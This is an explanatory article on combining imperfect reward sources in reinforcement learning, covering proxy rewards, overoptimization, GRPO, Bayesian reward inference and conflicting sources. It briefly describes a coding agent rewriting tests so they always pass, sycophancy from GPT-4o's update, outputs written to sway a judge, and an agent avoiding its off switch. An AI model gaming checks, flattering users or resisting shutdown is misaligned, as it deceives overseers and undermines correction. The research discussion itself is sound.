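# Combining Reward Signals from Multiple Imperfect Sources in Reinforcement Learning

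## What a reward source is and how it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that may come from a formula an engineer wrote, a program that checks answers, or a neural network trained on people's judgements. A reward source is anything that provides information about how good the agent's behaviour is. No source captures exactly what people want, so engineers often train on several at once, hoping that one will be right where another is wrong. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on why the sources differ and how training combines them.

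### True reward and proxy reward

At each step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. Its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the reward function $r(s, a)$ assigns a number to what it did. The expected return of a policy is the total reward it collects on average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

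Here $T$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest $J$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F.

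Suppose someone mounts the sensor directly above the heater. The agent can then collect full reward by keeping the air around the sensor warm while the rest of the room stays cold. The reward computed from the sensor is a proxy reward, which training uses in place of the true reward. The true reward would rank behaviour the way the people in the room would, but nobody ever observes it directly.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the true reward as $r^*$ and the proxy as $\tilde r$, and call the difference $r^* - \tilde r$ the proxy gap. How the gap varies across answers matters more than its size, because a proxy that scores every answer one point too high still ranks them all correctly. They call a proxy misspecified when it gets the ranking wrong. Misspecification also covers wrong assumptions about how to interpret a source, such as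 treating a careless rater's choices as careful ones.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that must pass a software test. The agent may rewrite the test so that it always passes, which earns full reward without fixing the program.

### The kinds of source and their usual faults

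Demonstrations are records of someone doing the task. A system can imitate them directly or use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward that the demonstrator seems to have been pursuing. But people make mistakes. If a driver misses an exit by accident, an algorithm that treats every recorded move as deliberate will infer that the longer route was better.

Judging which of two outputs is better is usually easier than producing a good one, so much of the data for language models consists of comparisons. These comparisons reflect the raters' tastes. Wang and colleagues explain that raters find complex answers hard to assess and tend to take length as a sign of thoroughness. They cite work by Singhal and co-authors in which answers grew steadily longer during training and length accounted for a large part of the measured improvement. Raters also favor an authoritative tone and answers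 that agree with their own opinions. Rewarding agreement produces sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

Anyone can read a hand-written reward, but its author can only provide for situations they thought of. For example, someone who wrote "1 if the temperature is within two degrees of 70" probably wasn't thinking about where the sensor would hang.

Verifiers are programs that check an output against a fixed criterion, such as a known answer or a unit test. They are often quite reliable on that criterion, but it covers very little of what makes an output good. If a verifier checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, it gives the same score to a valid derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

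Reward models and judges can score almost anything. A reward model is a neural network, usually trained on human comparisons, that assigns a score to an output. A judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. Both are most reliable on outputs similar to their training data, and reinforcement learning tends to move the policy away from such outputs. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens (the word fragments that language models process) because an accident of training made the reward model score those tokens highly. A judge also has the blind spots of its underlying language model, and an output can contain text written to sway its verdict.

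These sources can share errors. A reward model trained on raters' comparisons learns their preference for long answers and adds errors of its own, so agreement between the model and the raters is weak evidence that a long answer is good.

### How rewards train a language model

For a language model the state is a prompt $x$ and the action is a whole completion $y$, the model's answer. There is normally one reward per completion and no discounting. The standard reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first completion:

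$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities best fit the recorded choices. The formula uses only differences between scores, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. A score of 3 from one model may therefore not mean the same thing as a 3 from another, which is a problem when adding them.

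Training against the reward model starts from a language model that already works, and engineers usually charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge is the KL penalty. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over completions drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much likelier the new policy makes them than the starting model does. The number $\beta$ sets the price. Lambert derives the policy that solves this problem exactly: it makes each completion likely in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The exponential shows what a mistake in the reward costs. Take two completions that are equally good and equally likely at the start, and let the reward model overrate one of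 them by half a point. With $\beta = 0.5$ the optimal policy produces the overrated one 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$ it does so 148 times as often. The penalty limits the damage, but it contains no information about which scores are mistaken.

Best-of-$n$ involves no training. The system draws $n$ completions and keeps the one with the highest score. The distance from the starting model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for $n = 16$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. Because the system keeps the top score, it also selects for completions whose scores are too high by mistake.

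Many current systems update the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced. The model writes a group of $G$ completions to the same prompt, each receives a reward $r_i$, and the advantage of completion $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the completion more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to its size. If one of four completions passes a verifier, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and the advantages are about +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. If two pass, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all four pass or all four fail, every difference from the mean is zero and the prompt gives no reward signal. Dividing by the standard deviation gives lopsided groups larger advantages, so a variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division.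 The division also cancels the scale of a single reward or a finished sum, so doubling every score leaves the advantages unchanged. It does not cancel differences in scale between the separate rewards inside a sum.

### Overoptimization

When a policy trains hard enough against an imperfect proxy, the proxy score keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, optimised against the proxies, and recorded how the gold score changed. Under best-of-n, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and $\alpha$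 and $\beta$ are fitted constants ($\beta$ is not the KL penalty coefficient here). This score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and then falls. They chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it also predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. A KL penalty helped no more than early stopping would have, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

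The gold standard in that experiment was itself a learned model, so the curves show how one model departs from another and only by analogy how it departs from people. Later work has found the same pattern in many other settings. Wang and colleagues report it for methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, where it sometimes appears within the first pass through the data. They also report it for a broad class of methods that, like best-of-n, select among outputs. Judges that reason before they score do better on validation tests than judges that answer at once, but their lead shrinks and often reverses when a policy trains against them. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less. Wang and colleagues call the eventual drop a "structural guarantee", which seems too strong, because a proxy can be imperfect without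 its errors making the true reward fall.

### Three reasons why sources differ

When two reward sources score the same answer 0.9 and 0.3, how the designer should respond depends on why the scores differ.

They may be noisy readings of one quantity, like two raters of equal skill who both try to judge whether a summary is accurate. The difference is then error, and averaging reduces it. Gao and colleagues work out the case in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Of each point gained on the proxy, the share that is real is

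$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\text{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

When the true reward and the noise have equal variance, half the measured gain is real. Averaging four independent readings cuts the noise variance to a quarter, so 80% of the gain is real. The real share is never negative, so this kind of noise can slow progress but can't turn it into decline. The decline in their experiments must therefore have another cause, which averaging may not remove. For example, if all the raters prefer longer responses, averaging over more raters won't remove that preference.

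The two scores may instead describe different parts of the goal. If a verifier gives 0.9 for correctness and a judge gives 0.3 for clarity, both can be right. Taking their mean, 0.6, sets how much correctness makes up for a lack of clarity, but doesn't give a better estimate of anything. This tradeoff can also shift by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model became markedly sycophantic. In its early assessment, OpenAI wrote that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Because the changes arrived together, we can't tell how much the clicks contributed, but the episode suggests that adding a useful source isn't always safe.

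The scores may also come from people who want different things. In an early paper on this problem, *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, Shelton (2000) explained that merging several rewards into one number can discard information that the agent needs. His example is a home entertainment system that picks television programmes for whoever is in the room, with the number of people paying attention as its reward. The system cannot determine from a reward of 2 which two people were watching. Giving every resident a dial for sending rewards does not help much, because a resident who habitually sends numbers twice as large should not get twice the control.

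Shelton also built a small simulated environment in which adding the rewards fails. An agent stands at a junction between two loops. One person receives reward each time it goes round the left loop, and the other each time it goes round the right. The sum is as high when the agent circles one loop forever as when it divides its time between them, so maximizing the sum can leave one person with no reward. Shelton's algorithm kept the rewards separate and gave each person equal voting power over the policy. It then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of votes in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. The agent learned to choose a direction at random at the junction, and when one person left, it switched to the other's preferred policy without further training. Equal voting power was a judgement about fairness that Shelton put in by hand rather than deriving it from the rewards.

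### Where the combination happens

Engineers can combine sources at five points between gathering information and updating the policy. At the earliest point, they combine the evidence itself, using Bayesian inference to turn demonstrations, comparisons and hand-written rewards into a single posterior, a probability distribution over what the true reward might be. This keeps track of uncertainty but requires an explicit assumption about how each source errs.

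A simpler and very common method is to collect a score from every source and combine the scores into one training signal, using a function called an aggregation rule. The choice of rule matters a lot when sources conflict. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.6, a median of 0.8 and a minimum of 0.1. The right choice is the minimum if the low score comes from the only source that detected a serious flaw, or the median if the low score is a glitch.

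A third option, with GRPO, is to compute an advantage for each reward separately and add the advantages. This gives a different result from adding the rewards first, because each reward is normalized on its own. A designer who doesn't want to trade some goals against others can also maximize one reward while constraining the rest to stay above a minimum.

The last option is to choose one source for each task. Lambert describes the final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a step-by-step reasoning model, as using verifiers for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests. With only one source per prompt, scores cannot conflict, but there is also no second score that could reveal errors in the first.

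## Combining evidence about the reward with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule lets a designer combine sources before any training starts. The designer lists candidate true rewards and gives each a prior, its probability before any evidence arrives. For each source the designer also needs a likelihood, the probability that the source would produce this evidence if a given candidate were the true reward. Multiplying the prior by all the likelihoods, then rescaling so that the results sum to one, gives the posterior:

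$$P(r \mid e_1, \dots, e_n) = \frac{P(r)\prod_{i} P(e_i \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r')\prod_{i} P(e_i \mid r')}$$

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the sources err independently. If one rater copies another, the formula counts the same opinion twice and the posterior becomes too narrow. The likelihoods are also assumptions, and most of the work in this approach goes into choosing them.

### Feedback as a noisy choice

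It isn't obvious how to write a likelihood for something like a shove. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one formula that covers many kinds of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$. Each option stands for some behaviour $\psi(c)$ by the robot, and people tend to choose options that stand for better behaviour:

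$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how carefully the person chooses, and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. With two options and $\beta = 1$ this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The kinds of feedback differ only in the options and in what they stand for:

| Evidence | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
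| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | That behaviour |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have done | That behaviour |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly by the push |
| Switching off | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | Stopping there or carrying on |
| Proxy reward | Every proxy the designer could have written | What the robot does under that proxy in the training environment |

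Suppose a household robot has two equally probable candidates for the true reward. Under the first, people want a clean rug, and walking round it is worth 2 points more than walking across. Under the second, they want speed, and walking across is worth 1 point more. A person compares the two routes and picks the one round the rug. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of that choice is 0.88 under the first candidate and 0.27 under the second, so the probability of the first candidate rises from 50% to 77%. The person then demonstrates the task, this time with a third option of cutting across a corner, whose value is halfway between the other two. They walk round the rug. The probability of that demonstration is 0.67 under the first candidate and 0.19 under the second, which raises the probability of the first candidate to 92%.

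If $\beta$ is zero, the person chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows, each choice approaches a hard constraint that the chosen option must be worth at least as much as every other. Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using an exponential. Of all the distributions in which a person's choices fall short of the best option by a given amount on average, the exponential one has the highest entropy, so using it adds no assumptions beyond that average.

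They tested the hard-constraint version on a simulated robot arm that had to balance efficient movement against keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. A proxy reward that worked in two training environments eliminated many of the 1,371 candidate weightings of these aims, but the remaining ones produced different paths in two test environments, some too close to the person. Adding one improved path and one comparison left only weightings that produced the right path in all four environments. The demonstration used consistent answers and a known true reward. Contradictory answers could have eliminated every candidate, which would have exposed the conflict, whereas the noisy version always returns a posterior, however badly the sources conflict.

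Putting all feedback into one posterior also lets an agent calculate which kind to request next. In the grid worlds that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

However, the formula needs the right set of options, which nobody observes for demonstrations and corrections. If a robot assumes a person could have taken a corridor that was locked, it will infer that the person dislikes the corridor. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

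### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) had already worked out the case of proxy rewards in *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. Her reward works in tests on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later comes across lava, which Alice never thought of, and if it takes her reward literally, it may drive straight in. But her reward gives no evidence about whether lava is safe, because a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests.

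To express this in a formula, they assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let $w^*$ be the true weights, $\tilde w$ the designer's weights and $\tilde M$ the training environment. The feature expectations $\tilde\phi$ are the average amounts of each feature that the robot brings about in $\tilde M$ when it follows $\tilde w$. The likelihood is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big)$$

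so designers tend to write proxies that lead to truly good behaviour in the environments they test. Inverting this gives the posterior

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*)$$

where $Z(w^*)$ adds up the same exponential over all the proxies that the designer could have written. Without lava in the training environment, the amount of lava is zero under every proxy. The lava weight then drops out of both the numerator and $Z$, and if the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for lava is simply the prior. The weight on grass does affect behaviour in training, so the proxy does provide evidence about it.

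Computing $Z$ exactly requires finding the robot's best plan for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it, either by sampling proxies or by assuming, as a simplification, that the designer had given $\beta$ demonstrations with feature expectations $\tilde\phi$. In the second approximation, trusting the designer more means assuming that she gave more demonstrations.

Maximising expected reward over a fixed posterior is the same as maximising the average reward function. Averaging removes the uncertainty, so the posterior alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. The robot therefore planned for the worst case among several reward functions sampled from the posterior. It trained on maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass, then moved to maps with 5% lava, where it entered the lava less often than a robot that followed the proxy literally. This held even when it had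 only 50-dimensional sensor readings and no lava detector, although all the methods did much worse when the proxy used the output of a terrain classifier.

A cautious robot of this kind also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Asking the designer would be better, and *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) develops that idea. Its system proposes new environments, the designer revises the proxy, and each revision counts as further evidence.

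### One reward for each environment

A designer who has to write one reward for many environments often fixes the robot's behaviour in one and breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward $\tilde\theta_i$ for each environment $\tilde M_i$. Each one is an observation of the same true reward $\theta$, so their likelihoods multiply:

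$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, \tilde M_i)$$

The likelihoods have the same form as in inverse reward design. Two of these rewards can have quite different weights without conflicting, provided that the behaviours they lead to are both good under some common reward.

Ratner and colleagues compared writing separate rewards with ordinary reward design in two user studies. In the first, 30 people set reward weights with sliders for five grid worlds. In the second, 60 people did the same for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Everyone used both methods. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and scored 84.6% higher for ease of use. In environments that participants had not seen, it also gave 69.8% less regret, which is the true reward lost by not acting optimally.

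Some of that gain might have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from dividing the task. To check, Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the single rewards that participants had written for all environments together. This reduced regret in the grid worlds, but separate rewards for each environment still did better in both studies.

In follow-up grid-world experiments, the average reductions were smaller, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret. Separate rewards helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. They helped little when every environment contained all five, because the designer had to consider every tradeoff in each one. Participants also saw the path the robot was supposed to take, so they never had to decide what they wanted the robot to do. The studies therefore measured how well people can translate a clear goal into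 numbers, which is only part of designing a reward.

### Four kinds of feedback in one model

The methods so far rely on small environments or simple reward functions. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, apply the same recipe to neural networks. They write a separate likelihood for each of four kinds of feedback:

- For comparisons they use the Bradley-Terry formula on the total reward of each behaviour.
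- For demonstrations they apply the noisy-choice formula at every step, using the long-run value of each available action.
- A rating places the total reward, plus noise, in one of several ordered bands, which need not be equally wide.
- An emergency stop becomes more likely as the agent's losses from poor actions build up.

A network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of every action in every state. Together these define a distribution $q(R)$ that approximates the posterior, and training maximises

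$$\sum_{m} \mathbb{E}_{R \sim q}\big[\log P(D_m \mid R)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(R) \,\|\, P(R)\big)$$

where $D_m$ is the feedback of kind $m$. An extra term keeps the rewards consistent with the estimated action values. Taking logarithms turns the product of likelihoods into a sum, so no one has to set a weight for comparisons against ratings by hand. The coefficient $\lambda$ only controls how strongly the prior $P(R)$ holds the result back.

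The assumed noise still acts as a weight. If the designer assumes that raters are more careful, their comparisons have more influence on the result. The advantage is that noise levels, unlike weights on loss terms, describe how people behave, so experiments can help to set them.

Baur and colleagues trained policies on the inferred rewards in six simulated tasks. A score of 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour:

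| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a pendulum) | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 93.5 |

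Using all four kinds of feedback was the most dependable choice, though in LunarLander it did worse than using demonstrations alone. Training separate reward models and averaging them did much worse than combining the feedback in one posterior, scoring 54.9 on the cliff grid and 59.9 on LunarLander. Some of the advantage of combining kinds of feedback over using just one came from having more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues kept the total fixed, one informative kind often beat a mixture in the grid worlds, though mixtures still did well on the other tasks.

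They also tested incorrect noise assumptions by making the feedback noisier than the model expected or changing how readily the simulated supervisor stopped the agent. In the cliff and sparse-reward grids, corrupting comparisons, ratings or stops left the combined model with at least 90% of its normal score. Corrupting demonstrations cut it to 38% and 50%. Each of these grids had only one demonstration and 384 other pieces of feedback, so the number of observations from a source is a poor guide to its influence.

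All the feedback was simulated, and these corruptions did not give any source a different goal. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about unreliable sources, but not about sources that consistently point to the wrong reward.

### When the sources contradict each other

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives an example of such a conflict. Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she almost always eats cake. Her words strongly suggest that she prefers toast, and her choices strongly suggest that she prefers cake. At least one of these conclusions must be wrong. Multiplying the two likelihoods gives every candidate reward a very low value, because each candidate makes one of the two observations nearly impossible. Rescaling then turns these values into an ordinary-looking posterior, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe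 as "garbage after normalization".

A single reward weight $\theta$ is enough to show the problem. Suppose two sources report 0 and 10, the prior is flat, and the designer assumes that each report equals $\theta$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The posterior is then

$$P(\theta \mid 0, 10) \propto e^{-\theta^2/2}\, e^{-(\theta - 10)^2/2} \propto e^{-(\theta - 5)^2}$$

This is a bell curve around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. Both reports lie about 7 standard deviations from 5, so the agent is confident of a value that neither source gave. The width doesn't depend on how far apart the reports are, so reports of 4.9 and 5.1 would have produced the same posterior. The disagreement affects only the product of the likelihoods before rescaling, whose peak is about 70 billion times smaller than it would be if the two reports agreed. Rescaling removes this difference.

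The result changes if the designer assumes a different kind of noise. Laplace noise has a density proportional to $e^{-|\text{error}|}$. The posterior is then flat between 0 and 10, because the two errors add up to 10 for any value in that range, and it falls off outside. About 91% of the probability lies between the reports. Cauchy noise has a density proportional to $1/(1+\text{error}^2)$. The posterior then has two peaks, near 0.1 and 9.9, each almost seven times as high as the posterior at 5.

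The difference comes from how strongly each assumption penalises large errors. Under Gaussian noise, the penalty is proportional to the square of the error, so two errors of 5 together receive half the penalty of a single error of 10. Under Laplace noise, the two penalties are equal. Under Cauchy noise, a large error is penalised only slightly more than a medium one, so it is more likely that one source is badly wrong than that both are moderately wrong. Statisticians call the Cauchy distribution heavy-tailed because large errors are relatively common under it, and they call the Gaussian light-tailed.

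Statisticians studied this problem long before it came up in work on learned rewards, and *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews 50 years of their research. Andrade and O'Hagan (2011) point out that the choice of distribution matters most when sources conflict, and that heavy tails can allow the inference to reject an outlier where light tails cannot. For example, with Gaussian noise, adding a third report of 1 to the reports of 0 and 10 moves the posterior to 3.7 and makes it even narrower. With Cauchy noise, the posterior has a main peak near 0.6, more than 50 times as high as the remaining bump near 10.

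When the sources agree, a heavy-tailed model can give similar results to the light-tailed one it replaces, and *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2021) lists this as a requirement. The Cauchy posterior in the two-report example behaves this way in that it has a single peak when the reports are no more than 2 apart. But the proofs cover fairly simple models, and O'Hagan and Pericchi noted that the results did not extend to models as complex as those in routine use. Later work, such as *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025), has extended the theory within regression, but regression models are still much simpler than a neural network that scores language.

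The noisy-choice formula can also produce false confidence. Suppose Alice says 50 times that she prefers toast but chooses cake 50 times, and the designer treats each of these as an independent comparison with $\beta = 1$. If $\Delta$ is how much better toast is than cake, the likelihood is $\sigma(\Delta)^{50}\sigma(-\Delta)^{50}$, which peaks at $\Delta = 0$ with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The agent becomes confident that Alice hardly cares which she gets, although neither her statements nor her choices indicated indifference. More data of the same kind would make it more confident, because the formula models every contradiction as a new random error and cannot represent a source that is consistently wrong.

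Heavier tails can't help if the sources share an error. If the true weight is 0 and both sources report 10, the posterior is centred on 10 under all three kinds of noise. Adding a third source doesn't solve the problem, because two sources with the same error can outweigh a third that is right. When sources disagree, identifying the correct noise assumption takes evidence beyond the reports, such as a record of each source's past mistakes, which some methods for weighting expert advice use.

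### Modelling the bias

One remedy is to model the mistakes more accurately. If Alice chooses cake in moments of weakness, the designer can write a likelihood that gives extra weight to immediate pleasure, and her choices will no longer contradict her words. Researchers have built such models for people who plan only a few steps ahead or undervalue the future, and have inferred each person's bias and preferences together.

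But behaviour alone can't establish which bias a person has. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. The paper shows that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. This holds because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. Alice's behaviour fits a person who likes cake and plans well, but also one who hates cake and always does the opposite of what she wants.

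Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and reward together. The simplest pairs include absurd ones, such as those describing a person with no preferences who happens to follow $\pi$, or a person whose only goal is to do exactly what she does. For any reasonable explanation, there is also an equally simple one in which both the reward and the planner are reversed. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language.

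The result already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly, so more observations wouldn't help. Asking Alice wouldn't solve the problem either, because her answers are also behaviour, and interpreting them requires assumptions about how honest and self-aware she is. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's goals or rationality that observation alone can't supply. One such assumption, used in the noisy-choice formula, is that people usually choose what is better for them.

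Bias models can still be useful. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share many of these assumptions, and a designer can build some of them in. But the result means that no amount of data will prove a bias model right, and a mistake in the model again produces confident likelihoods that conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore aim for methods that tolerate some misspecification. Their own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, keeps a wider range of candidate rewards when there is a conflict.

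## Turning two conflicting reward functions into a range of candidates

Alice's words suggest a reward function that favours toast, but her choices suggest one that favours cake. The agent can't tell from the two reward functions which one rests on a bad assumption. Her choices may be misleading, or she may have praised toast only to impress her friends. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the agent fall back on a broader distribution over reward functions and narrow it later, when it has better evidence.

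The method starts with two finished reward functions, each a weighted sum of features of the world, with weight vectors $\tilde\theta^1$ and $\tilde\theta^2$. The goal is a distribution $p(\theta \mid \tilde\theta^1, \tilde\theta^2)$ over candidates for the true weights. How broad the distribution should be, and in which directions, depends on what the agent will do with it.

### Why a learning agent needs a broad distribution

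An agent that maximises the average of its candidate reward functions gains nothing from having a wider range of them, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues have in mind an agent that can still learn. This agent has to earn reward, ask questions and keep its options open at the same time, because a household robot shouldn't have to find out how to paint the walls before it bakes a cake.

A broad distribution helps an agent ask about more things, because it only asks about things on which its candidates differ. If every candidate rewards using soap when washing dishes, the robot never asks about soap. That saves Alice some time if the candidates are right, but if they are all wrong, the robot won't find out by asking.

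To keep options open, Krasheninnikov and colleagues adapt attainable utility preservation, a method from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) designed for agents whose reward may be wrong. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions. The agent measures how much each action would change its ability to earn reward under each one, and subtracts a penalty for that change from its own reward. In small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to discourage side effects.

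Krasheninnikov and colleagues use the candidates in their distribution as the auxiliary rewards, and they count only losses:

$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\max\big(Q_\theta(s,\varnothing) - Q_\theta(s,a),\, 0\big)\big]$$

Here $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the reward that the agent can expect under candidate $\theta$ if it takes action $a$ now and acts well afterwards, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

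$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\, \text{Impact}(s,a)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much it cares about keeping options. Turner and colleagues put their penalty inside the reward, which discourages any plan that will close off an option at some point. Krasheninnikov and colleagues apply theirs only when the agent chooses its next action, so the agent can begin such a plan and stop just before the step that can't be undone.

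Suppose the agent has flour and two equally likely candidates, one under which a cake is worth 1 and one under which toast is worth 1. Both dishes need dough, and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.98. Making dough brings both dishes closer, so it has no impact and the agent goes ahead. Once the dough is ready, baking a cake is worth 0.5 on average, but it gives up toast worth 0.98 under the other candidate, so the average impact is 0.49. With $\lambda = 1$, baking scores 0.01 and waiting scores 0.49, so the agent waits, which gives it time to ask Alice. The agent can protect only the options its distribution covers. If the distribution also contains a candidate that favours pasta, which takes flour rather than dough, the agent will stop a step earlier and keep the flour.

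Turner and colleagues had pointed out a drawback of counting only losses. Suppose the agent predicts that someone will switch it off if it does nothing. Avoiding the switch increases its ability to earn almost any reward, so a penalty on losses alone won't discourage it. Turner and colleagues therefore penalised gains as well. The concern applies here too, because the agent is supposed to rely on people to correct it later, and the tests described below don't include an off switch.

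### Four properties of a good distribution

Krasheninnikov and colleagues list four properties, which they call desiderata.

Two of them are about including the true reward when the inputs are wrong. Perhaps each weight in each input has a small chance of being corrupted, independently of the others. Where the inputs disagree on a weight, one of them is then probably right, but the first input may be right about some weights and the second about others. The distribution should therefore include every recombination, meaning every list that takes each weight from one input or the other:

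$$\Theta^{\text{indep}} = \{\theta : \theta_i \in \{\tilde\theta^1_i, \tilde\theta^2_i\} \text{ for every feature } i\}$$

The inputs may also be wrong about how much one feature matters relative to another, given by the ratio $\theta_i/\theta_j$. The true ratio may lie between the two that the inputs imply, so the distribution should cover all the ratios in between.

The next property is informativeness. If both inputs lead to the same behaviour, the candidates should lead to it too. Let $\mathcal F^\theta$ be the feature expectations of an agent that pursues $\theta$, and $\mathcal F^\theta_i$ its entry for feature $i$. The strong version applies to each feature separately:

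$$\mathcal F_i^{\tilde\theta^1} = \mathcal F_i^{\tilde\theta^2} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal F_i^{\theta} = \mathcal F_i^{\tilde\theta^1} \text{ for every candidate } \theta$$

If both inputs lead a robot to use the same amount of soap, every candidate must lead it to use that amount too, even if the inputs disagree about everything else. The medium version applies only when the inputs lead to the same expectations for every feature. The weak version applies only when all the recombinations also lead to those expectations.

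Finally, the distribution should be balanced, so that the behaviours that the two inputs recommend are about equally likely:

$$p\big(\mathcal F^\theta = \mathcal F^{\tilde\theta^1}\big) \approx p\big(\mathcal F^\theta = \mathcal F^{\tilde\theta^2}\big)$$

Without balance, the impact penalty would protect one option much more strongly than the other.

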